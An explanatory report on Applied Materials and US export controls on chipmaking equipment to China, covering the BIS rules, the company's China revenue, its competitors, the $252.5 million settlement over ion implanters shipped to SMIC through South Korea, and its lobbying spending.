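# Applied Materials and US export controls on chipmaking equipment to China

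## What Applied Materials makes and what the US rules restrict

Applied Materials, Inc. is an American company that builds and services the machines chip factories use to make semiconductors. Founded in 1967 and based in Santa Clara, California, it is the largest maker of these machines in the United States. China is one of its main markets. Since 2020 the US government has limited which machines, parts and services may go to Chinese chip factories, partly to hold back China's production of advanced chips for artificial intelligence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these limits.

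Applied Materials (2026) reported revenue of $24.0 billion for the first nine months of fiscal 2026 and about 38,900 full-time employees in July. Revenue in the last quarter, which ended on 25 October, was $10.4 billion, 53% more than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). Applied called itself the world's number one maker of semiconductor and display equipment in internal documents that BIS investigators later obtained. That was a fair description in 2022, but ASML of the Netherlands passed it in annual revenue in 2023. The other big toolmakers are Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

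Factories build chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, by repeating a fairly small set of operations hundreds of times. Applied sells machines for most of these operations, according to the *Industry Segment Operations* note in its accounts. Deposition machines lay a very thin film of material on the wafer. Etching machines remove chosen parts of that film. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Other Applied machines heat the wafer briefly, polish it flat, or measure it and look for defects. Applied does not make lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern with light and are the subject of the best-known export restrictions.

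Applied also supplies spare parts, software and field engineers for machines it has already sold. Its services division brought in $1.8 billion of the company's $9.1 billion in revenue in the quarter to July 2026. The division made up a larger share of the order backlog, 48% in October 2025, according to Applied Materials' annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025). A chip factory needs this support for as long as its machines run, so a limit on servicing affects plants that bought their equipment years ago.

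### Why governments control the machines

Developers train and run large AI models on many advanced processors, which only factories with the right machines can make. In *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue for controlling those machines. Processors fail or become obsolete within a few years, they say, so smuggling them provides only a temporary supply, while withholding the machines limits what China can produce for much longer.

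Export controls are also more effective because so few firms can make the critical machines. ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and in 2018 US officials began working with the Dutch government to keep them out of China. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in 2023 to align their controls. None of the three can keep a type of machine out of China alone if a competitor in another country sells a similar one.

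Egan and Nie support the MATCH Act, a 2026 bill that would tighten the limits. They concede that US controls have intensified Beijing's efforts to build its own machines, but reply that Chinese engineers already learn the trade from imported machines and from the foreign firms that service them. Applied Materials tells its investors that the rules have increased its exposure to both foreign and Chinese competitors. Neither the think tank nor the company measures how much faster China's toolmakers are advancing because of the controls, which matters a good deal to the case for the policy.

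Tool controls, which cover chipmaking machines, their parts and their servicing, are separate from AI chip controls, which cover finished advanced processors and remote access to them. BIS writes both, and news reports often confuse the two. The latest AI chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced processors anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop firms from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting computing power abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and none concerns chipmaking machines. Processor designers such as Nvidia have to work out what the rule means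 for their sales, but any effect on Applied is indirect, through its customers' orders.

### How a shipment comes under the rules

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern these exports, and BIS has authority over a shipment only if the item is "subject to the EAR". That includes everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. For example, sending an American-made part from a Korean warehouse to China is a "reexport", which can need a licence just as a shipment from California can.

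Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made item stays outside the EAR if controlled US content makes up no more than a set share of its value, usually 25%, including for most shipments to China. Controlled content is, roughly, the American parts, software or technology that would need a licence if sent to the same destination separately. BIS can lower the share to zero for particular goods, and has done so for some chipmaking machines.

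The foreign direct product rule can subject an item with no American parts to US export controls if its maker used certain US technology or software, or a plant that depends on US equipment. BIS has written several versions of the rule, and each applies only to specified products going to specified destinations or customers. CNAS describes the rule as power over any product made anywhere with American technology, which is too broad.

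US export rules can cover only part of a machine, as BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* shows. The order closed a case over shipments of ion implanters to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which Applied settled in February 2026 for $252.5 million. The implanters had a working core of several modules, which Applied traditionally built in Gloucester, Massachusetts, at a plant it acquired with Varian Semiconductor in 2011. They also had an outer enclosure and a "factory interface" for automation and safety, which came from Asia by way of Singapore. Only the core was subject to the EAR, because neither the *de minimis* rule nor the foreign direct product rule covered the enclosure and the interface, even though nobody could safely run the machine without them.

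An item subject to the EAR has a classification, usually a five-character code from BIS's control list. Code 3B001 covers the more advanced or sensitive chipmaking machines, which suppliers need a licence to ship to China. Code 3B991 covers a wide range of more ordinary machines, which suppliers can generally ship to China without a licence. Items subject to the EAR that have no code of their own are "EAR99", the least restricted group. Applied's ion implanters fall under 3B991. Most of the machines Applied sold to SMIC between 2016 and 2020 were 3B991 or EAR99, and it exported them without a licence.

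Whether a machine needs a licence depends on its destination as well as its classification code. One that needs a licence for China may need none for Japan. Under the EAR, goods that pass through a third country on their way to China count as exports to China.

Whether a shipment needs a licence also depends on the customer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and each entry specifies which items subject to the EAR a supplier needs a licence to send to that organisation. BIS can also use an "is-informed letter" to tell a single company that particular shipments now need a licence. These letters take effect without public rulemaking.

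The US rules therefore restrict listed customers and certain types of machine separately. A 3B991 machine that Applied could send to an unlisted Chinese chipmaker without a licence requires one if the buyer is SMIC. Applied needs a licence to send a 3B001 machine to China even if the buyer is not listed.

A supplier that needs a licence can still ship if it applies first and BIS approves. By BIS's count, Applied has sought more than 1,100 licences, including over 100 for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022. The supplier can lose a sale during the wait, because a customer that needs to equip a factory may not hold the order open.

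### The rules since 2020

SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker and is partly state-owned. Its processes range from 350 nanometres down to 7, with smaller numbers indicating more advanced chips. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent Applied an is-informed letter requiring a licence to send SMIC certain items, including 3B991 machines, because of the risk of military use. On 18 December it added SMIC and several subsidiaries to the Entity List, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion and evidence of SMIC's dealings with the country's military industry. From then on Applied needed a licence to send SMIC anything subject to the EAR, however simple. BIS said it would presume denial for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nanometres or below and judge other applications case by case.

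In 2022 BIS sent letters to Applied, Lam and KLA restricting shipments to advanced plants in China, then turned the restrictions into rules for the whole industry, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. The October 2022 rule created a new export-control code for certain deposition machines. It also required a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the supplier knew that the item would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese factory, whether or not the factory's owner was on the Entity List. For logic chips, such as processors, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or any design with non-planar transistors. Memory chips had separate thresholds. Applied uses "leading-edge" in its accounts for 7 nanometres and smaller, so the rule can cover a Chinese factory whose chips the company would not call leading-edge.

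The same rule also required US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supplying or servicing equipment for these advanced factories, even when the equipment was not subject to the EAR. This was a serious change for a company with field engineers stationed near its customers. An American engineer could no longer fit a foreign-made spare part in an advanced Chinese plant without a licence, however little US content the part had.

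BIS revised the rules in October 2023. It dropped the 2022 code and put a longer list of deposition, etching, lithography and other machines under 3B001. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to other countries under a US arms embargo. For certain lithography machines bound for advanced production, it cut the *de minimis* share to zero unless the country of export had its own control on them. It relaxed the limits on people by exempting individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in listed allied countries.

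In December 2024, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, many of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, and set new controls on 24 types of chipmaking machine. Two new foreign direct product rules extended US authority to machines made abroad, one based on the machine and its destination, the other on the customer. BIS exempted shipments from Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries, but not from Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, all places where Applied has manufacturing operations. Applied complains in its annual report of rules "with disparate impact on companies in different jurisdictions". The company has an obvious interest in making this complaint, but the list of exempt countries partly supports it.

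Until September 2025, a company that was not itself on the Entity List could generally buy freely even if a listed company owned it. Applied kept shipping to such affiliates of SMIC after December 2020. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any business in which they hold 50% or more, alone or together. About six weeks later, on 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, so the rule is still not in force as of early December 2026. BIS gave no reason for the extra two months, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties them to the US-China trade truce.

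With that rule on hold, BIS resumed sending letters to companies. On 28 April 2026 Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had told several toolmakers the week before to halt certain shipments to two factories of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Applied, Lam and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. The report relies on unnamed sources. The department declined to comment, and the three companies did not immediately respond.

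BIS might prefer a letter to a general rule because a supplier could plausibly say that it did not know either factory was advanced, and a letter naming the factory removes that excuse. The website of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, advertises 28- and 22-nanometre technology at Fab 6 in Shanghai, which is outside the 2022 threshold, but Freifeld's sources say Huali began developing 7-nanometre chips there in 2025. The other factory, 8a, is apparently still under construction and does not appear on the website. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the move but told Freifeld that it would have no effect unless it also covered shipments from the US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries.

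## What the company's accounts show about its China business

Applied's annual sales to China were higher in every full year after 2020 than in 2020, while BIS kept adding restrictions. The table gives the figures from the company's annual reports and quarterly results.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue ($ billion) | China revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17.20 | 5.46 | 32% |
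| 2021 | 23.06 | 7.54 | 33% |
| 2022 | 25.79 | 7.25 | 28% |
| 2023 | 26.52 | 7.25 | 27% |
| 2024 | 27.18 | 10.12 | 37% |
| 2025 | 28.37 | about 8.5 | 30% |
| 2026 | 34.45 | – | – |

China's share of revenue peaked at 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2024, which ended in January 2024, according to chief financial officer Brice Hill in Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The table has no full-year China figures for fiscal 2026, but China accounted for $2.09 billion, or 27% of revenue, in the second quarter, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Applied Materials (NASDAQ: AMAT) Reports Record Q2 Revenue* (2026). Applied Materials reported $2.51 billion from China, or 28%, for the third quarter.

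Applied also reports China's share of revenue from chipmaking systems and services alone, which is lower than its share of the whole company's revenue. In the last quarter of fiscal 2025, China supplied 25% of systems and services revenue and 29% of total revenue. The difference comes mostly from machines for making display panels. In the quarter to July 2026, China made up 26% of systems and services revenue, according to Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That works out at about $2.3 billion, so roughly $200 million of the China total came from the company's other businesses, chiefly display, which took in only $294 million worldwide. Comparing the 29% of total revenue in 2025 with the 26% of systems and services revenue in 2026 would suggest a fall that may not have happened.

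### How the share can fall without a fall in sales

In the quarter to July 2025, China accounted for $2,548 million of Applied's $7,302 million in revenue, or 35%. A year later it accounted for $2,506 million of $9,115 million, which the company gives as 28%. Applied's sales in China fell by less than 2%, and China's share of revenue fell mainly because sales elsewhere grew.

China's share fell because sales in the rest of the world rose 39%, from $4,754 million to $6,609 million. Sales in the United States doubled and sales in South Korea rose by almost a third, as chipmakers bought equipment to meet demand from AI data centres. China would have had to buy about $3.5 billion of equipment and services to keep its 35% share. Even if its purchases had grown by 10%, its share would have dropped to 30%.

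China's share of Applied's revenue rose in fiscal 2024 partly because revenue from elsewhere fell by about 11%, from $19.3 billion to $17.1 billion. Revenue from China rose 40%. Without China, Applied would have reported lower revenue in a year it presented as one of growth. The dollar figures are a better guide than the share to the effect of the tool controls, though both also reflect changes in demand.

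### Why sales rose after the 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule restricted supplies to advanced factories, but Chinese companies were mostly building less advanced ones. Applied could still sell customers not on the Entity List the machines to make chips at 28 nanometres and above, which go into cars, appliances, industrial equipment and power supplies. In August 2026 Hill said that China revenue would increase in calendar 2026, led by investment in 28-nanometre production.

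Much of the peak came from memory orders. Chinese makers of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, received a large batch of equipment in late 2023 and early 2024 for production not covered by the rule's memory threshold. China's share of Applied's revenue rose from 27% in the quarter ending in July 2023 to 44% in the next quarter, stayed above 40% for two more quarters, and then fell to 32%. Steady factory building would be unlikely to cause such a large rise and fall within a year.

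Some buyers were probably stockpiling as well. A Chinese chipmaker that expects tighter rules has good reason to order machines and spare parts before it needs them. Applied's China revenue may have fallen in fiscal 2025 because customers had bought ahead, but also because the memory orders ended and new restrictions arrived. Applied books a sale the same way whether the customer installs the machine at once or stores it, so its revenue figures cannot show how much each factor contributed.

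The US House's bipartisan Select Committee on China found the same increase across the industry in its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from Applied, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and nearly 39% of the five toolmakers' combined sales. The committee's complaint was largely that the sales were legal, and it did not say that they broke the law. It called for countrywide controls in place of bans on particular Chinese chipmakers.

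### Forecast losses and later results

Soon after BIS issued each main rule, Applied estimated how much it would cost the company. These forecasts are useful because Applied had to make them before it knew how its customers would respond. They are hard to check because Applied does not report what it would have sold without the rules.

In October 2022, Applied Materials said that the new rule would cut revenue in the quarter then ending by about $400 million, and it lowered its forecast for the quarter from $6.65 billion to $6.4 billion. It then reported $6.75 billion, more than it had expected before the rule. Parts shortages were easing at the time, which let Applied finish more machines, so the rule may still have reduced revenue. Any loss was too small to show in the next year's accounts, as China revenue in fiscal 2023 was within $10 million of the year before.

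Applied forecast that the December 2024 rules would cost it about $400 million in fiscal 2025, around half of that in the second quarter. Its China revenue fell by about $1.6 billion that year, four times as much. The fall was not all due to the rules, because fiscal 2024 included the unusual memory orders. Chief executive Gary Dickerson attributed the company's slow growth in fiscal 2025 to trade restrictions and an "unfavorable market mix", meaning that spending outside China had grown fastest on kinds of equipment in which Applied was weak.

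The affiliates rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions to companies that listed firms own, provides the least evidence. Applied expected it to cost $110 million in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 and $600 million in fiscal 2026. Parameter, a financial news site, reported that the rule blocked the $110 million of shipments until the US government reversed it after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. Fiscal 2026 began on 27 October 2025 and BIS suspended the rule on 10 November, so the rule was in force for only two weeks of that year, too short a time to test the $600 million forecast properly. The forecast may be tested if the suspension ends in January.

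Hill gave a broader estimate in November 2025. According to Applied Materials' record of the call, he said the restrictions had closed about a tenth of the China market to the company in fiscal 2024 and over a fifth in fiscal 2025. He gave no dollar figure for lost revenue. Applied's systems and services revenue from China was about $7.6 billion in fiscal 2025. If a fifth of the market was closed, and Applied would have won the same share of that part as it did of the rest, it missed roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion in sales. This would be a serious loss, at 5% to 7% of the company's revenue, but the figure depends on Applied's own estimate of the closed market and on an assumption about market share that nobody can check.

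Applied's expectations for China have also changed quickly while the main rules stayed in place. In November 2025 Dickerson expected spending on chip factory equipment in China to fall in 2026. By May Applied expected its own China revenue to be flat or slightly higher over the calendar year, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Applied Materials, Inc. Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call*, and by August it expected an increase. The August forecast came about four months after the Commerce Department reportedly sent letters halting certain shipments to two Hua Hong factories. Either Applied lost little revenue because of the letters or demand from other Chinese customers more than made up for the loss.

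### Lam Research

Lam mainly sells etching and deposition machines. It faces the same US rules as Applied but depends more on memory makers. China provided 43% of Lam's revenue in the September 2025 quarter, 26% in the June 2026 quarter and 35% in the September 2026 quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

Between the two September quarters, China's share of Lam's revenue fell by eight percentage points because Lam's revenue from everywhere else grew much faster, as Applied's did. Lam's sales to China still rose by roughly a quarter, from about $2.3 billion of its $5.32 billion total revenue in the first quarter to $2.89 billion in the second.

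The rebound from 26% to 35% took a single quarter, and the published rules on chipmaking machines did not loosen in that time. A few large deliveries can evidently move the figure by more than most rule changes have. Applied's slightly higher share than Lam's in the middle of 2026 therefore means little, especially since the two companies' quarters end about a month apart.

Lam said in its quarterly filing that the licence requirements had reduced its China revenue, could reduce it further, and exposed the company to more foreign competition. EconoTimes notes that the filing did not name any company that stood to benefit. Applied makes the same argument, which can be tested against its competitors' sales.

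### Whether rivals took the sales

In November 2025 Dickerson said that foreign competitors could still sell to Chinese customers that Applied could no longer serve, according to TrendForce, a market research firm, citing Reuters. He described the rules correctly. The House committee likewise found that differences between US, Japanese and Dutch controls had let foreign toolmakers sell to Chinese companies that American ones could not supply. The claim about lost business depends on how much they sold.

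TrendForce also reports that Dickerson said Applied could no longer supply China's memory chip sector or its market for older types of chip. This cannot be right as worded, because nine months later the company expected production of 28-nanometre chips, an older type, to lead its growth in China. Presumably he meant particular customers within those markets.

Applied's China revenue rose 39% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024, close to the growth in the combined China sales of the four toolmakers other than ASML, which rose somewhat more than a third. The committee's total for all five toolmakers rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, but ASML accounts for about half of that increase. Its China sales went from €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion, mostly for lithography machines, which Applied does not make. The comparison is rough because the committee counted sales to Chinese companies, while Applied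 counts everything it ships to China.

Tokyo Electron is a better test because it competes with Applied in deposition and etching. China provided about a quarter of its sales in the year to March 2023 and more than 40% in each of the next two years, a bigger rise than Applied's from 28% to 37%. Some of that increase could well be business that US rules kept from Applied. But Tokyo Electron also dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material before lithography, and Chinese factories needed more of these as they bought more from ASML. Its regional sales figures do not show how much of the increase came from each source.

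Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly from a smaller base. Naura, the largest, reported revenue of 29.8 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) for 2024, up 35% from 2023. Applied's China revenue also grew, by 40% in fiscal 2024, so Naura's gains that year did not come from a decline in Applied's sales there. But in the first nine months of 2025 Naura's revenue rose by about a third, while Applied's China revenue fell by about 16% in fiscal 2025. Chinese factories may have bought domestic machines to replace American ones they could no longer get. Beijing had also been pressing them to buy domestic equipment since before the 2022 rule.

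The sales figures make it plausible that Applied lost some business to Tokyo Electron and, from 2025, to Chinese toolmakers. They do not show that rivals made all the sales that the rules blocked Applied from making. Dickerson said in November 2025 that Applied was "maintaining market share" in the parts of the market where it could operate. Measuring its losses in the other parts would require knowing which orders it had to refuse and who filled them.

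### Who the customers are

Applied's annual reports name only customers that provide at least 10% of revenue. In fiscal 2024, the company's best year in China, these were Samsung of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan. SMIC and every other Chinese chipmaker therefore each accounted for less than 10% of revenue, or about $2.7 billion, but the reports don't give the exact amounts.

Applied's accounts do not separate sales to Chinese-owned factories from sales to foreign-owned ones. Applied assigns revenue to a country according to where it ships the product, and several foreign chipmakers have large plants in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi, and TSMC makes processors and other logic chips in Nanjing. A machine shipped to any of these plants counts as a China sale, just like a machine shipped to SMIC. The distinction matters when interpreting the $10.1 billion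 in China sales for fiscal 2024, because equipment in a Samsung plant adds much less to Chinese companies' production capacity than the same equipment in a SMIC plant.

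## The enforcement record on shipments to SMIC through South Korea

Applied's accounts do not show how much SMIC buys, but according to BIS's February 2026 order, SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020, before the restrictions. Applied had supplied SMIC since the chipmaker's founding in 2000, and by September 2020 SMIC considered Applied its "most important business partner and ally" in the industry. Varian, the Applied subsidiary that makes ion implanters, expected to sell SMIC $52 million of products in the fourth quarter of 2020.

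The order concerns 54 ion implanters that Applied sent to SMIC through South Korea in 2021 and 2022 without a licence, and two more that it tried to send. Applied admits the conduct but says it misunderstood the rules. The internal messages BIS published are the best evidence for judging that explanation.

### From the first plans to the last shipment

Applied's export compliance staff, the Global Trade Group, began discussing the Korean route in spring 2020, before BIS restricted sales to SMIC. They thought the US government might soon treat SMIC and some other customers as military end users. Until then Applied had built the working cores of its implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. It made its last unlicensed direct shipment on 21 September 2020.

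Four days later BIS sent the is-informed letter, and Applied needed a licence to send SMIC the implanters. That same day, the Global Trade Group told senior executives that Applied could no longer export or reexport certain US-origin items to SMIC. The next day a managing director at Varian told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. On 8 November Applied tried to send an implanter from Korea to SMNC, SMIC's subsidiary in Beijing. This was the earliest of the 56 violations BIS charged.

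From October 2020 Applied also sought licences to keep shipping implanters directly from Gloucester. It was still waiting for them in January 2021, a month after the United States added SMIC to the Entity List. That month a Varian managing director warned that competitors were "knocking on their door" with offers to deliver at once, and Applied's leaders told SMIC's leaders that they would push to release the Korean-built machines as soon as possible. The first machine left Korea on 23 March 2021.

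Applied sent SMIC 37 implanters in 2021 and 17 more in the first half of 2022, the last on 3 June. Of these 54, 29 went to SMNC. SMIC had told Applied that a lack of implanters was delaying SMNC's expansion. Eight went to SMIC's South China subsidiary in Shanghai, which SMIC set up to make chips at 14 nanometres and below. BIS's last charge concerns an attempted shipment on 18 July 2022, one of two that failed. The order gives no reason for either failure.

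All this happened before the October 2022 rule on advanced factories. Applied broke restrictions on a particular customer rather than on a type of machine or factory. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well toolmakers have complied with the broader rules that followed.

### How the dual-build process worked

Applied called the new arrangement "dual-build". When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules that make up an implanter's core. Applied then shipped the unfinished modules to its Korean subsidiary with the parts needed to complete them, such as power supplies and controllers. Some of these parts were foreign-made, but they too came from the Gloucester inventory.

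The Korean subsidiary had mainly refurbished used implanters until then. Applied expanded its plant, bought test equipment for it and hired a local contractor, Global Engineering, for some of the labour. Workers there finished the modules, tested them and sent them to SMIC's factories. Installers in China then added the outer enclosure and factory interface, which still came from Singapore.

Korea supplied labour but hardly any parts. Applied's lawyers told BIS that in some cases a high-voltage power supply, a cable and some minor parts may have reached Korea from elsewhere. Of the 54 implanters, 31 were high-current models, which include a "facilities" module that supports the rest of the machine. Those modules were stored in Korea and shipped out unchanged.

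Applied used the process only for SMIC. It kept shipping implanters to all its other customers from Gloucester and expanded production there during the same period, so a capacity shortage does not explain the move. The process also preserved most of the revenue at risk. Applied estimated its implanter revenue from SMIC at $112 million to $150 million a year, and the cores it sent through Korea in just over 14 months were worth $118 million.

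### Whether the machines were still American

The Global Trade Group concluded that the work in Korea made the implanters foreign-made under "substantial transformation", a test from customs law. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs' Substantial Transformation Test* that, under this test, a product comes from the country where it acquired a new name, character or use. Applied's staff gave most weight to the hours of labour in Korea. The company's export system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block if a shipment met the criteria on a checklist.

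If the implanters were foreign-made, the *de minimis* rule could take them outside the EAR altogether, provided that controlled American parts made up no more than 25% of their value. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* (2026), another law firm's analysis, parts that needed a licence only because SMIC was on the Entity List did not count as controlled at the time. An implanter made largely of American parts could therefore have stayed within the limit.

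BIS rejected the argument. The EAR cover US-origin items wherever they are and do not mention substantial transformation. BIS considered the implanters US-origin because Applied began building them in the United States for SMIC's orders and sent nearly everything needed to finish them from Gloucester. It held that assembly and testing abroad do not make such a machine foreign-made if they involve "little or no" foreign content shipped from outside the United States. The *de minimis* rule applies only to foreign-made items, so BIS did not have to consider any percentage. The hours of labour in Korea affected neither the machines' origin nor whether the *de minimis* rule applied.

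Applied might also have failed the customs test, though BIS did not decide the point. US customs officials generally doubt that assembly alone transforms a product whose essential character already exists, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). It would be especially hard to argue that the modules left untouched in storage had been transformed, unless customs treated the whole implanter as a single product.

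But Fenwick also partly supports Applied's reading. The EAR define neither "US origin" nor "foreign made", and BIS had published very little guidance, so companies widely used the customs test. ArentFox Schiff complains that BIS rejected that test without supplying a usable replacement. Exporters still do not know how much foreign content makes a machine foreign made, or whether some parts matter more than others. The same machine could be Korean for customs purposes and American for export controls.

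Wiggin and Dana ask what would happen if a company shipped a complete kit of unassembled parts abroad, or if the foreign subsidiary had designed the machine, and how much motive should matter. BIS stressed that Applied set up the process to keep selling to a single listed customer, yet a machine's origin would not normally depend on why its maker chose to finish it in Korea. If motive does count, a company that moved the same work to Korea to save money might be treated differently.

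These questions now matter less for sales to SMIC itself. BIS has since cut the *de minimis* share to zero for certain chipmaking machines bound for SMIC and extended a foreign direct product rule to the company, so a supplier may need a licence even for a machine that is plainly foreign-made. The uncertainty remains for other kinds of goods and for many other listed customers.

### How the investigation became public

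Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts sent Applied a subpoena in August 2022, the month after the last attempted shipment. Applied disclosed it that October as a request for information on "certain China customer shipments". The subject became clear in November 2023, when *Applied Materials under US criminal probe for shipments to China's SMIC* (Freifeld, 2023) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the Justice Department was criminally investigating shipments through Korea. Applied's shares fell 7.3%, although the company also published quarterly results that day.

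BIS sent a subpoena the same month. According to a company filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, the prosecutors sent another in February 2024, as did the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors. Asia Financial reported that the Commerce Department later sent a further subpoena.

BIS's order later confirmed the route and most of the other details in Freifeld's report. One of her sources had said the case involved hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment, but BIS's charges covered $126 million of equipment. The source may have been wrong, or may have counted shipments that BIS investigated but did not charge. As long as Applied keeps to the terms of the settlement, BIS cannot bring new proceedings over any transaction it investigated in the case.

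In its *Form 8-K* (2026), Applied Materials announced on 11 February 2026 that the Justice Department and the SEC had closed their inquiries without enforcement action. The filing gives no reasons. To convict Applied of a crime, prosecutors would have had to prove that it broke the rules wilfully. They may have accepted that it had made a mistake, or doubted that they could prove otherwise.

### The penalty and its terms

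The penalty is twice the value BIS put on the equipment.

| | Implanters | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Completed shipments | 54 | $118,450,150 |
| Attempted shipments, at $3.9 million each | 2 | $7,800,000 |
| Total value | 56 | $126,250,150 |
| Penalty, at twice the total | – | $252,500,300 |

The law sets the maximum penalty at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At the flat rate, Applied would have owed about $21 million. BIS estimated that the two implanters Applied tried to send were worth $3.9 million each, more than any of the 54 that arrived. Valuing those two at the average of the 54 would have lowered the penalty by less than 3%.

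BIS usually settles for less than the maximum penalty, often much less, because it gives credit for mitigating factors (Dibble and McBride, 2026, *Export Enforcement Update*). In June 2026, for example, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). The penalty was half the value of the sales, a quarter of the rate Applied paid. Applied's penalty is the second-highest BIS has imposed in a stand-alone enforcement action, according to Wiggin and Dana. The disk-drive maker Seagate paid more, $300 million in 2023, also over sales to Huawei, Supply Chain Dive reported.

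Applied could easily afford the fine, a charge equal to about 3% of its operating profit for the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Applied Materials (2026) reported that the company paid in full in the second quarter of that year. Applied also admitted the conduct BIS alleged and gave up its right to a hearing or court review.

Applied must conduct two internal audits of its compliance with the current rules on chipmaking machines sent to or within China. The report on 2026 is due to BIS by 1 July 2027, and the report on 2027 by 1 July 2028. If Applied finds possible violations in an audit, it must give BIS the documents. The order does not require anyone to publish the results.

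BIS also imposed a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it. If the denial took effect, it would bar Applied from any transaction in items subject to the EAR, which Dibble and McBride call "effectively the death penalty" for a company so dependent on exports. BIS can lift the suspension if Applied fails to pay or to deliver the audits on time, but ArentFox Schiff points out that a new export violation would not be enough. Applied has already paid, so BIS can now lift the suspension only if Applied fails to deliver the audits on time.

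BIS (2026) announced that the compliance employees and senior trade and production executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for Applied. The agency did not name them or say whether the company had dismissed them.

### Mistake or evasion

Lawyers disagree about what BIS found. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes BIS as citing "evidence of active evasion". ArentFox Schiff says that BIS does not accuse Applied of trying to evade the controls. The order supports that reading, because BIS repeatedly calls the company's legal view a misunderstanding and did not charge Applied under the EAR's separate provisions on evasion and on knowingly breaking the rules. The finding is weaker than a court's would be, because Applied settled and nobody tested the evidence at a hearing.

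The pending licence applications count in Applied's favour, because a company trying to hide its dealings with SMIC would be unlikely to keep asking BIS for permission to sell SMIC the same kind of machine. BIS's press release makes Applied look worse, because it says that Applied shipped the implanters without applying for and receiving a licence. That may be accurate for the shipments from Korea, because the applications described in the order were for direct shipments from Gloucester.

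On the other hand, the order does not mention Applied ever telling BIS about the Korean route or asking whether it was legal. This is the most damaging gap in its defence, because Applied often sought licences and knew how to ask BIS a question. McBride and Dibble (2026), in *$253M Settlement Raises the Bar on Re-Exports, 'Dual‑Build' Models*, advise companies in doubt to get a formal ruling before they build a process on a favourable assumption.

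Applied also had a strong motive not to wait. It believed that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. That seems high for a customer that had bought $1.4 billion of machines over about five years, though SMIC was expanding and Applied may have included parts and services. Managers feared that SMIC would switch permanently to foreign suppliers if the licences came too late.

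McBride and Dibble see the internal emails and checklists as evidence of conscious risk-taking. The emails show that Applied moved the work to Korea to keep selling to SMIC without a licence, but not that anyone at the company thought this was illegal, and BIS quotes no employee who raised a doubt. The checklist fits either reading, because staff who sincerely believed in the customs test would also have needed a way to apply it.

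Avoiding a licence requirement is not in itself illegal. BIS acknowledges that companies may put American parts into foreign-made products, and some of those products fall outside the EAR. Applied probably believed it had found a lawful way to avoid the requirement. But its argument was weak for machines it had begun building in Massachusetts and finished with parts sent from there, and it had good commercial reasons not to examine that argument closely.

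## What lobbying records and public statements show

Applied spent more each year on lobbying in Washington while federal investigators were looking into the Korean shipments. Its yearly total rose from $830,000 in 2019 to $3.34 million in 2025, according to OpenSecrets, a group that compiles lobbying disclosures (Applied Materials, 2026).

| Calendar year | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $830,000 |
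| 2019 | $830,000 |
| 2020 | $950,000 |
| 2021 | $1,210,000 |
| 2022 | $1,910,000 |
| 2023 | $1,990,000 |
| 2024 | $2,410,000 |
| 2025 | $3,340,000 |
| 2026, first quarter only | $760,000 |

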